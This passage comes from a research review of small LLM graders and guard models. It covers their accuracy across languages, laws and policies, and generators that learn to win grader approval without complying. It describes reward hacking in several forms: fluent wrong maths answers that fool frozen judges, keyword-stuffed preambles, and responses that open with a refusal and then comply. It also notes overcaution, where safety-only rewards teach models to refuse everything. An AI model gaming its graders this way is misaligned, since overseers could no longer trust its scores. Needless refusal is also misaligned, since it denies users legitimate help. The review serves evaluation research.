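KC took ten good answers per language and damaged each in five ways, such as cutting sentences, changing numbers or padding the text with repeated sentences. Each type of damage had a mild and a severe version. The grader compared every damaged answer with its original twice, with the order swapped the second time. This made 200 calls per language, and the original was always the correct choice.

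| Language | Accuracy | Same choice in both orders | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25.0% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 17.5% |

If the grader never declared a tie, these figures imply that in Swahili it was right in both orders for 40 of the 100 pairs, wrong in both for 8, and changed its choice with the order for the other 52. In English it was right in both orders for 63 pairs and wrong in both for none. Accepting only choices that were the same in both orders would therefore have removed every error in English but left 37 pairs undecided. In Swahili it would have left more than half undecided, and a sixth of the accepted choices would still have been wrong.

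The last column is the only direct evidence here on output length. The grader favoured answers padded with no new content more often in Hindi than in English. KC's overall reliability score, which ranks Hindi as the most reliable language, doesn't reflect this difference because it penalises a preference for length only above 50%.

The samples are too small to establish the size of any of these differences. The padding figures come from 40 calls per language, so the gap between English and Hindi is 3 calls versus 10. All 200 calls in a language also come from the same ten answers, so one unusual answer affects a tenth of them. The damage may also have differed across languages, because one type removes capitalised words and other likely names, and Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters. The low accuracy in Swahili is the clearest warning sign, but it also needs a larger test.

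### Other subjects and kinds of record

Accuracy can differ just as much between subjects. The graders tested by Laddha and colleagues were much better at school arithmetic than at everyday common sense, even with an answer key. Hu and colleagues found similar gaps in legal compliance. Their classifier, which judged whether a flow of personal information was appropriate, was right in 89.6% of cases under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, but in only 39.3% under HIPAA, the US law on health records. There were only 107 HIPAA cases, but always giving the more common verdict would have been right in at least half of them. The classifier's overall accuracy of about 92% is a poor guide to its accuracy under a particular law.

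In Feng and colleagues' comparison, DynaGuard-8B, a guard built for conversations, was much less accurate on records of agents' actions. Their precision and recall figures imply that nearly all the extra errors were false rejections.

| DynaGuard-8B | Conversations | Agent records |
|---|---|---|
| False approval rate | 31% | 27% |
| False rejection rate | 9% | 45% |

Counting only missed violations would make the guard look slightly better on agents. The two tests also used different policies, so the type of record may not be the only cause of the difference in scores.

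### Different levels, same order

Switching graders can also change the scores. The most detailed evidence on compliance comes from Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*. They turned rules from public documents, including AI companies' specifications and financial regulations, into test prompts for seven generators. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the responses, and two other models regraded a sample of them. All three graders are large models.

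The table shows how far the second and third graders moved the compliance scores of five of the seven generators, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how often these graders gave the same verdict as Claude.

| Generator | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Agreement with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.020 | −0.053 | 83–85% |
| GPT-4o | +0.090 | −0.093 | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.058 | −0.104 | 71–72% |
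| Gemma 2 9B | +0.109 | −0.107 | 67–70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.087 | −0.154 | 64% |

Gemma 2 9B's score varied by 0.216 depending on the grader, but the order of the generators barely changed. Gemini and GPT-5.4 ranked all seven in the same order, and Claude's ranking differed only in swapping two generators whose scores were 0.02 apart. A company could therefore use any of the three graders to choose between generators, but not to check whether a generator meets a fixed target. On 40 prompts testing the strictest rules in OpenAI's specification, the measured violation rate for OpenAI's own GPT-4o was 22.5%, 35.0% or 42.5%, depending on the grader.

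Gemini was more lenient than Claude on outputs from every generator except Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it was stricter. Subtracting a constant from each grader's scores therefore wouldn't fully correct for differences in leniency.

Agreement was lowest on the generators that complied least. Rhodes and Singer attribute this to weaker models producing more borderline responses. Part of the drop may be statistical, because graders agree more often by chance when nearly every verdict is "compliant".

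Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, found the same pattern with five graders, none of them small. Gemma-4-31B gave higher average scores than the other four on all five parts of the rubric. For staying within the rules, it gave an average of 4.58 out of 5, compared with 3.71 from GPT-5.5. All five graders ranked GPT-5.4 first among 17 generators, but the share of its conversations that passed ranged from 33.8% with GPT-5.5 as grader to 58.6% with Gemma. To pass, a conversation needed at least 4 points for following the workflow, among other conditions. On that item, Gemma gave GPT-5.4 an average of 4.03 and GPT-5.5 gave it 3.25, so a moderate difference in scores became a large difference in pass rates. Laskar and colleagues point out that, without human labels, Gemma's leniency doesn't prove that it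 was wrong.

Small graders seem to differ even more in strictness. Suleymanov and colleagues gave several small guard models 50 responses that experts had confirmed as harmful. WildGuard flagged all of them, Llama Guard 3 flagged 98%, ShieldGemma 2B flagged 34% and ShieldGemma 9B flagged none.

It is less clear whether small graders would agree on the order. Rhodes and Singer say their results do not bound what a smaller grader would report. They also ranked generators by averages over many responses, which removes much of the noise in single verdicts. Tiwari's two small graders, which ranked individual answers, matched the human order poorly.

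### When the rules change and the input doesn't

To test whether a grader reads its policy, researchers can keep the input the same and change the rules so that the correct verdict flips. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 265 images and 2,000 combinations of image and policy. For example, a policy for medical education allows nudity that a family policy forbids. A grader that looks only at the image gives both combinations the same verdict, so it gets one right and one wrong, and its accuracy is about 50%. The benchmark therefore also has a paired score, which gives credit only when the grader handles the flip correctly.

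| Grader | Accuracy | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 51.4% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 |

The small models without special training almost never followed the change. Larger models did better, but a 7-billion-parameter model that Song and colleagues trained on this task did best.

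A change of policy can also change the share of inputs that are violations. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied five policies to one set of images. None of the images broke the most permissive policy, but 59% broke the strictest, which forbids even a kiss. A grader that approved every image would therefore be 100% accurate under the most permissive policy and 41% accurate under the strictest.

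#### Tests with text

*LPG* includes a similar test for text. It took cases that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B correctly changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to apply user-written rules, did so in 36%. The comparison needs some caution, because a verdict can change to "safe" only if the grader first called the case a violation. Qwen3-4B was much worse at that, with an F1 of 26.9% under the full policy, compared with 56.6% for DynaGuard-8B.

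When the researchers deleted all the rules instead, every model called almost everything safe, so the graders did respond to the policy. A list of rules may prompt DynaGuard to check for violations, but its verdict then depends largely on how bad the content looks, which would explain both results.

Hu and colleagues edited individual rules, such as how long a company may keep data or who may receive a document. Their classifier has two outputs, one for "compliant" or "violation" and one for "safe" or "unsafe". The first output was right both before and after the edit in 21 of the 30 cases where the edit reversed the correct verdict, and in all 30 control cases, where the edit made no difference. The second output was right on all 30 reversals but on only 24 controls. It labelled keeping data for 14 days unsafe, although the limit was 90 days before the edit and 30 days after. Two outputs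 of the same small model can therefore respond differently to the same rule change. The test covered only five types of rule, so these counts are a poor guide to how often this happens elsewhere.

### How a grader can ignore its rules

If every training example comes with the same policy, a grader can learn to predict the labels from the graded output alone. The policy text never varies, so it doesn't help predict the labels, and training doesn't reward using it. A test with the same policy can't detect this, because a grader that doesn't use the policy scores as well as one that does.

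The effect can be partial. Suleymanov and colleagues give the example of a health company that allows general wellness advice but forbids diagnoses and prescriptions. Suppose a grader learned from its training that medical advice is a violation, which puts G, the gap between the Yes and No logits, at −3. If the company's rule allowing wellness advice raises G to −2, the score rises from 0.05 to 0.12, but the grader still rejects the advice.

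A grader can also approve what the rules forbid. Feng and colleagues gave user-written rules to Qwen3Guard models, which have learned a fixed list of harms. The 4-billion-parameter version caught 27.4% of violations in agent records and 1.9% in conversations. Most of these rules presumably covered things that aren't on that list. SingGuard's results on unusually strict policies, described earlier, show the same tendency in a general model.

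Training on varied policies reduces the problem. Feng and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on examples that included the same agent record under different permissions. Its accuracy on the conversations rose from 51.6% to 71.8%, although the training focused on agents. Song and colleagues trained a model on pairs in which one policy allows an image and the other forbids it, and penalised the model unless its score for "violation" was clearly higher under the stricter policy.

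How well a model's performance carries over to new policies may depend on its size. When the 7-billion-parameter PolicyShiftGuard was tested on unfamiliar policies instead of ones like those in its training, its paired score fell only from 73.8 to 70.4, but its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 69.9%. The 3-billion-parameter version's paired score fell from 79.0 to 50.5, and its accuracy from 86.6% to 61.1%.

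## Can a generator learn to win approval without complying?

A generator can learn to win approval without complying, at least in mathematics. When Wang trained small generators against small frozen graders, the graders approved many more wrong answers, while the generators' accuracy stayed flat or fell. Few experiments have tested this with a written policy. In the closest one, training mostly made the generator safer, but it showed signs of gaming with one reward design and one grader.

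### How selection helps and then hurts

A grader that makes many mistakes can still improve a generator. Suppose 40 of every 100 outputs comply, and a grader approves 80% of the compliant ones and 25% of the others. It approves 32 compliant and 15 non-compliant outputs, so keeping only the approved outputs raises compliance from 40% to 32/47, or 68%.

The 25% is an average, though, and the grader may nearly always approve one style of violation. Suppose 6 of the 60 non-compliant outputs confidently cite the right rule and then break it, and the grader approves 95% of these. It must then approve about 17% of the other 54. Suppose someone then retrains the generator to reproduce the approved mix, filters its new outputs with the same grader, and repeats both steps many times. Each round multiplies the share of each kind of output by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

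| Rounds | Compliant | Confident violations | Other violations | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 47% |
| 1 | 68% | 12% | 20% | 69% |
| 3 | 79% | 20% | 1% | 82% |
| 10 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 87% |
| 20 | 18% | 82% | 0% | 92% |

In the first three rounds, the filter mostly removes violations that the grader can recognise, and compliance nearly doubles. After that, almost everything left is either compliant or a confident violation, and the grader approves the violations more often. The approval rate rises throughout, so it doesn't show that compliance has started to fall.

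GRPO has the same weakness, because it reinforces any output that outscores its group.

### Which weakness comes first

Training can only reinforce outputs that the generator produces. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used this fact to predict gaming. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on mathematics with seven graders that compared its answers with a reference. Some graders approved answers with no content, such as the bare words "Thought process:". For each such pattern, they multiplied how often the generator produced it before training by how often the grader approved it. A pattern that makes up 4% of outputs and is approved 20% of the time scores 0.8%, while one that makes up 0.3% of outputs and is approved 60% of the time scores 0.18%.

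Gaming occurred in 12 of the main runs. The pattern with the highest product came first in all 12, while the pattern the grader approved most often came first in only six. A list of a grader's weaknesses is therefore not enough to predict which one a particular generator will exploit.

All 12 runs used hard problems, where few answers in a group of eight win approval. An answer's advantage is about 2.5 if it is the only one approved, but only about 0.5 if six are approved, so a fake answer that wins approval changes the generator much less on an easy problem.

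Lyu and colleagues found that the generator produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so they added the patterns to its earlier training data. Their results show which weakness comes first once a generator has learned such patterns, but not how often the patterns develop naturally.

A generator can quickly learn to game a verifier if it already tends to give wrong answers that the verifier accepts. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 56.2% of the test answers that the verifier accepted were wrong before GRPO began. After training on 320 sampled responses, the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, and correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

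### Early measurements of overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true quality of answers changes as a generator is optimised for an imperfect score. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator for the smaller models' scores. As optimisation continued, the score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose and then fell.

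Their measure of optimisation was KL divergence, which is larger the further the generator's output probabilities have moved from where they started. They wrote d for its square root. For best-of-n selection, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the true score followed

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how fast the improvement turns into harm. The score peaks at d = α / 2β and is back at its starting level at d = α / β. For reinforcement learning, the formula has β × log d in place of β × d. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models generally led to better true scores.

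The fall in true quality suggests that the grader makes errors that selection can exploit, such as the confident violations in the example, although unusual noise could also cause it. If a grader's score were the true score plus ordinary random noise, selection would partly reward luck, and the selected outputs would be worse than their scores suggested. But Gao and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions about the noise, that true quality would still rise with the score.

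*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimisation in methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model. Both studies were about general answer quality and used models to supply the "true" scores, so they give little indication of how soon gaming would start with a prompted grader and a written policy.

### Training against frozen mathematics graders

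Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* has the most detailed evidence on small graders. Wang fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, then trained them with GRPO on 5,473 other problems for 150 to 250 steps. The reward was the grader's corrected probability that the final answer was right. The eight graders had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their weights stayed fixed, and they were given no reference answers. Wang tested 12 generator-grader pairs, two to four times each.

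In each pairing, the grader kept the threshold at which it had approved 80% of correct answers before training. Graders that already approve many wrong answers have less room to get worse, so he measured how much of that room training used up:

fooled fraction = (false approval rate now − rate at the start) / (1 − rate at the start)

When the smaller generator trained against Qwen2.5-3B, the false approval rate rose from 26.5% to 86%. The fooled fraction is (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265), or about 0.81, where 0 means no change and 1 means the grader approves every wrong answer.

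The table shows all 12 pairings. The later false approval rates and the fooled fractions are averages over steps 101 to 150. Accuracy is the share of 200 unseen problems that the generator solved at step 150 when it always chose the most likely token. Before GRPO, accuracy was 33% for the smaller generator and 61% for the larger one.

| Generator | Grader | AUC at start | False approval at start | False approval later | Fooled fraction | Accuracy at step 150 |
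|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16.1% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28.2% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 26.5% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45.0% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 26.8% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 44.9% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43.0% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
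| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 21.8% | 54% | 0.41 | 61% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.808 | 35.9% | 78% | 0.65 | 59% |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.697 | 53.9% | 91% | 0.80 | 44% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | 55.5% | 98% | 0.97 | 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.702 | 54.7% | 99% | 0.98 | 47% |

(The 0.82 for Qwen2.5-3B differs from the 0.81 above because the rates in the calculation are rounded.)

Even the best grader ended up approving about half of the wrong answers. Average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting level in any pairing, and it dropped sharply with the weaker graders. On the unseen problems, Qwen2.5-3B approved 57% of the smaller generator's answers before training and 91% at step 150, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A developer without gold labels would have seen only the rise in approval.

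#### A control with gold labels

Accuracy might have stayed flat because the training was too short to teach any mathematics, rather than because of the grader. To check, Wang repeated the training with the gold label as the reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The larger generator gained 5.4 points on 500 unseen problems (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the same training could improve this generator when the reward was right.

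In the control, the smaller generator gained 2.2 points, with an interval of −1.5 to 5.9, so the recipe may explain why it didn't improve with Qwen2.5-7B as the grader. The recipe can't explain why its accuracy fell to 9% and 2% with the two weakest graders, because accuracy didn't fall in the control.

The accuracy of the answers sampled during training could also have misled a developer who did have gold labels. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, and for the larger generator with Qwen2.5-3B it went from 51% to a peak of 74%. But most of this rise came from less random sampling, which made the generator give its usual best answer more consistently. At step 50, that generator's accuracy was 23 points higher than before training when it sampled at temperature 1, but only 3.5 points higher when it always chose the most likely token, which could be chance.

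### Grader quality or the capability gap?

Wang also tested whether the speed and extent of gaming depend on the gap between the grader's ability and the generator's, or on the grader alone. The answer matters to anyone who plans to upgrade the generator but keep the same grader, because doing so shrinks the gap.

The gap between grader and generator is the grader's ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)) minus the generator's ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). It is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40 for Qwen2.5-3B with the smaller generator, and 1.49 for Qwen2.5-7B with the larger one. Despite its larger gap, Qwen2.5-3B reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 sooner, after about 26 steps rather than 90, and ended at 0.82, while Qwen2.5-7B ended at 0.41. The size of the gap therefore does not explain why Qwen2.5-3B was fooled sooner.

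A second comparison, which Wang also chose in advance, gave the same result. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after 19 steps despite a gap of 1.76, while Qwen2.5-3B took 37 steps with a gap of 0.99. The 0.5 threshold somewhat exaggerates the difference in the first comparison, because Qwen2.5-7B levelled off just below it. At a threshold of 0.3, the first comparison is 17 steps against 45.

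Both comparisons count against the gap explanation, but the full data are inconclusive. Across the 12 pairings, the final fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.69 with the grader's AUC (interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (interval −0.80 to 0.34). AUC seems to predict better, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations is −0.95 to 0.00. Neither AUC nor the gap was clearly correlated with the speed of gaming.

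The two measures are hard to separate because the gap is the grader's AUC on another scale, minus a constant for each generator. There were only two generators. In the seven pairings that used the smaller one, ranking the graders by AUC gave the same order as ranking them by the gap. Adding generators would do more to separate the measures than adding graders.

The experiment also barely covers graders weaker than the generator. Only Qwen3-0.6B had fewer parameters than its generator, and it solved 58.5% of the problems, nearly as many as the generator's 61%. Its final fooled fraction was about the same as Qwen2.5-1.5B's with that generator, but both were so close to 1 that any effect of the gap would have been hard to see. Kenton and colleagues tested a weaker grader directly in an experiment on debate training.

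### Differences between model families

Larger graders did better within each family, although the evidence is weakest for OLMo-2. Size is a poor predictor across families. With the smaller generator, the fooled fraction was 0.37 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 for OLMo-2-7B. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B had almost the same AUC before training (0.842 and 0.829), so they would have seemed about equally safe to train against on a static test. Both generators were Qwen models, and the order of the families might differ with other generators.

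Wang looked for a better predictor of the final fooled fraction than AUC. He compared eight candidates on the first eight pairings and picked the calibration slope, which measures how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with G, the gap between the Yes and No logits. The absolute correlation with the fooled fraction was 0.95 for the slope and 0.76 for AUC. He locked this choice and its predictions before analysing the runs with three new graders (Llama-3.1-8B and the two OLMo-2 models).

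AUC did better than the calibration slope on the three new graders. It ranked all three correctly, with an average error of 0.095 in the fooled fraction, while the slope reversed one pair and had an average error of 0.188. But a random guess puts three graders in the right order one time in six, so Wang calls the test inconclusive. The slope's lead on the first eight pairings may have come from picking the best of several candidates on very little data.

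### What the gamed answers looked like

One problem is to find how many pictures three children drew in total. The larger generator correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Qwen2.5-7B scored this answer 0.82.

This case is typical. An AI agent took 220 answers that had fooled the graders and sorted them by the first error in each. That error was a flawed plan, such as one with a missing step, in 127 answers, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misreading of the problem in 28. The answers contained no odd strings like those Lyu and colleagues planted, and they were not padded. In nearly every pairing, the wrong answers that won approval were shorter on average than those that didn't. Filters for strange text or excessive length would therefore have missed them.

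The generators already wrote fluent wrong answers before GRPO, and the graders approved some of them. The only wrong answers that clearly weren't fluent were those cut off at the length limit, and Qwen3-0.6B approved 97% of those too.

These results come from one dataset, one grading prompt and at most four runs per pairing. The graders gave one-word verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether graders that reason first are harder to game. Some gold labels were also wrong. Of 300 answers that the graders approved but the marking program rejected, 17 were correct, and 12 of those came from the larger generator's runs with Qwen2.5-7B. Correcting for this lowers that pairing's fooled fraction from 0.41 to 0.37. Most importantly for compliance, the graders judged whether answers were correct and had no rules to check them against.

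### When a model grades its own answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found similar gaming when the same model generated and graded the answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K problems and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then used DPO to make the approved answers more likely than the rejected ones. After two rounds, the share of test answers that the original model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou instead used an exact check of the final answer to choose the preferred answers, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed.

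Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. He did this to test how the room for gaming depends on accuracy:

approval rate = accuracy × (share of correct answers approved) + (1 − accuracy) × (false approval rate)

A generator that already complies most of the time has much less room for gaming, because the approval rate cannot exceed 100% and so can exceed accuracy by at most 100% − accuracy. With an accuracy of 21%, the maximum gap was 79 points, and the actual gap reached 74. When the model reasoned before answering and got 84% right, the maximum was 16 points and the actual gap was 9.

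#### Second opinions and repeat runs

The gamed answers also fooled graders that were not used in training. Llama-3.1-8B's false approval rate rose from 48% on wrong answers from before the last round of training to 57% on those from after it. The rate rose from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B. A panel that required approval from a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma grader still approved 65% of the wrong answers on average. When Zhou used this unanimous verdict as the training reward, the panel's false approval rate rose from 41% to 73%.

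Wang found weaker transfer between graders. Hardly any of the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen2.5-1.5B also fooled Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 7% to 36% of those that had fooled the larger Qwen graders. A second small grader may catch some gaming, but its approval is not independent confirmation.

When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, approval rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs, and the other two showed no sign of gaming. A single run without signs of gaming is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe to train against.

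#### Gaming without training

Selecting among outputs can produce the same effect without any change to the generator. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself. With one program per problem, the share it approved was 20 points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When it chose among 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%. Anyone who generates several outputs and keeps the one a grader scores highest runs this risk.

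#### Making the grader answer first

On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B approved 1.2% of the gamed wrong answers when the prompt made it write down its own answer before comparing it with the one under review. It approved 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer and reject if unsure. Zhou's explanation is that seeing a plausible answer draws the grader towards it.

This fix requires a grader that can solve the task. On the coding problems, it made an 8-billion-parameter grader overrate less but a 1.7-billion-parameter one overrate slightly more. It also requires a single answer to compare against, but there are usually many ways to comply with a written policy.

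### Other forms of gaming outside mathematics

Gamed outputs can be much easier to spot when there is no single correct answer. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to write realistic conversation, with Qwen2.5-3B as the grader. The models learned to write very long replies, repeat details of the conversation, ask needless questions and offer several alternative replies in brackets. A reward based on length reduced some of this but led to new tricks. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model not used in the training.

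*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a model whose scores rose after a change to its prompt alone. The grader gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. To raise the score, an automatic optimiser rewrote the model's instructions so that it opened every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those keywords. The preamble added nothing of substance. A compliance grader that looks for the policy's own wording could have the same weakness.

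### Training against a written rule

Few experiments train a generator against a small grader of a written policy and then check for gaming. The closest is *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), whose policy was a single question asking whether the response meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society. It mainly used Jev, a commercial grader that returns only a probability and is available only through an online service, so it isn't clearly a small model. The paper also trained against WildGuard, the 7-billion-parameter guard from the calibration tests. The generators were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

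On harmful prompts, the usual reward was 1 minus the grader's estimated probability of harm. On other prompts, the grader rewarded the generator for not refusing. Two other models, Qwen3Guard-8B and gpt-oss-120b, checked the responses but did not affect training. Passed harm was the share of responses to harmful prompts that a checking model classified as harmful but the grader confidently approved.

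The table shows two runs of each kind with Llama. HarmBench, a separate test, measures the share of harmful requests that succeed. That share was 28.7% before training.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Passed harm | HarmBench, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | Fell, in one run from 1.48% to 0.54% | 4.0%, 15.3% |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | Rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points | 16.3%, 16.7% |
| WildGuard's probability | Flat according to Qwen3Guard; rose in both runs according to gpt-oss, clearly in one (0.95% to 2.01%) | 4.0%, 6.3% |

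When Jev's probability was the reward, the harmful outputs that Jev passed, as identified by Qwen3Guard, became less common in all 11 runs across both generators. In seven of those runs, the drop was larger than chance would explain. The harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so missed cases made up a growing share of the remaining harm. This isn't gaming, because both kinds of harm decreased.

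The 0-or-1 reward used the same grader but had a worse result. A response with a 49% probability of harm earned as much as one with 1%, so training did not favor the clearly safe one. All eight responses received the same reward in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, so most of these groups provided no training signal. The HarmBench results still improved, so that test alone would not have revealed the rise in harmful responses that the grader passed.

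In the WildGuard runs, most of the responses behind the rise to 2.01% gamed the safety rule by opening with a refusal and then giving the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard classified few of these as unsafe, so the researchers would have found no increase if it had been the only checking model.

#### Human checks

Two people labelled 200 responses from two of the runs that used Jev's probability. Of the responses that Qwen3Guard had flagged but Jev had confidently approved, they judged only 13.3% harmful, so the passed-harm figures are probably several times too high. The two labellers often disagreed (kappa = 0.21). Nobody labelled responses from the 0-or-1 or WildGuard runs, so the evidence of gaming is weaker than the evidence that HarmBench results improved.

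#### Refusing as a way to comply

Responses also became less useful. The Llama models trained on Jev's probability won only 23% and 34% of comparisons with the original model on ordinary instructions. A generator rewarded only for safety may also learn to refuse everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives this risk as the reason for adding rewards for helpfulness and for not refusing when training a 4-billion-parameter generator against a guard of the same size. A compliance score would not reveal the problem, because refusing every request would comply with a rule against harm.

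#### Other rewards for compliance

*Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) used a trained grader to teach a model which instructions in outside documents to follow. The reward rose when the grader found that the model had followed an instruction it should follow, and fell when the grader found that it had followed one it should ignore. The grader judged one instruction at a time and did not apply a policy with many rules.

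*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) turned written policies into an exact checking program. Training on the program's verdicts reduced the share of an agent's trajectories that broke the rules from 37.2% to 10.3%. The agent also learned to avoid some actions altogether. Fluent wording can't sway the program's verdicts, but this approach works only for rules that can be written as code.

#### Why the safety results look better

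Part of the reason may be how easy it is to comply. A generator with 33% accuracy in mathematics often can't produce a correct answer, but almost any chat model can refuse a harmful request, and graders readily approve refusals. For harmful requests, honest compliance is therefore the easiest way to get a high score. Zhou's limit fits this explanation, since harmful responses were a minority from the start and left little room for gaming.

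Many written policies require more than avoiding harm. For example, a rule that financial advice must suit the customer's circumstances requires the generator to get something right, and a fluent answer can look suitable when it isn't. Gaming such a rule might look more like the gaming in Wang's mathematics experiments, but nobody seems to have tested this with a small grader.

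## Does reasoning or fine-tuning make a small grader harder to game?

Neither reasoning nor fine-tuning reliably makes a small grader harder to game. In one set of experiments, graders of 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained to reason like a much larger model. Generators trained against these graders also earned high scores from the larger model, but the best-documented generator did so by gaming both its small grader and the larger model. Fine-tuning makes small graders more accurate, but in mathematics it made one of them easier to game. None of these experiments trained a generator against a written policy.

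### Reasoning on a fixed test

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three Qwen3 models pick the better of two answers. Each model was tested with reasoning on, with reasoning off, and with reasoning off plus a rubric for the type of question. The pairs came from RewardBench, a public test with four categories. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and guessing would score 50%.

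| Grader | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no reasoning | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| 4B, reasoning | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |
| 4B, rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| 1.7B, no reasoning | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% |
| 1.7B, reasoning | 93.0% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| 1.7B, rubric | 87.3% | 49.7% | 84.5% | 63.4% |
| 0.6B, no reasoning | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
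| 0.6B, reasoning | 83.0% | 46.6% | 48.1% | 70.3% |
| 0.6B, rubric | 71.0% | 44.7% | 44.0% | 51.7% |

Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt added 4.5 points and used eight times as much. The gain from reasoning fits Apollo's finding that it helped small models most. However, Laddha and colleagues found that reasoning often made models less accurate at grading mathematics against an answer key.

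The safety questions are the closest to compliance grading, and reasoning helped little with them. The rubric, which describes a proper refusal and penalises refusing harmless requests, raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 11 points and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's by 13. Jayarao and colleagues say the rubric helps at every size, but it lowered the smallest model's score by almost 4 points. They report no results for a rubric and reasoning together.

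The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored below 50% on hard chat and safety even when it reasoned, which Jayarao and colleagues describe as worse than random. Part of the reason is formatting, since the model gave no readable verdict in 7.0% of the hard chat cases and 4.3% of the safety cases. If those counted as errors, its readable verdicts were right about 50% of the time in both categories, no better than guessing.

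Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter model less sensitive to irrelevant cues. Swapping the order of the answers left its choice unchanged 91% of the time with reasoning and 83% without. When another model padded the worse answer with extra words, the figures were 83% and 74%. These cues were fixed in advance, but a generator in training can keep trying new ones until one works.

### Training generators against both kinds of grader

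Liu and colleagues ran that harder test, using general instructions such as requests for essays or advice. They used gpt-oss-120b, a 120-billion-parameter open model, to score about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. The small graders learned to match these scores, and gpt-oss-120b was again the gold standard when it later scored the generators' answers.

The small graders were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The graders without reasoning learned to output a score directly. The others first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning along with its score, a method called distillation. They then trained with GRPO on this reward:

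1 − (predicted score − gpt-oss-120b's score)² / 81

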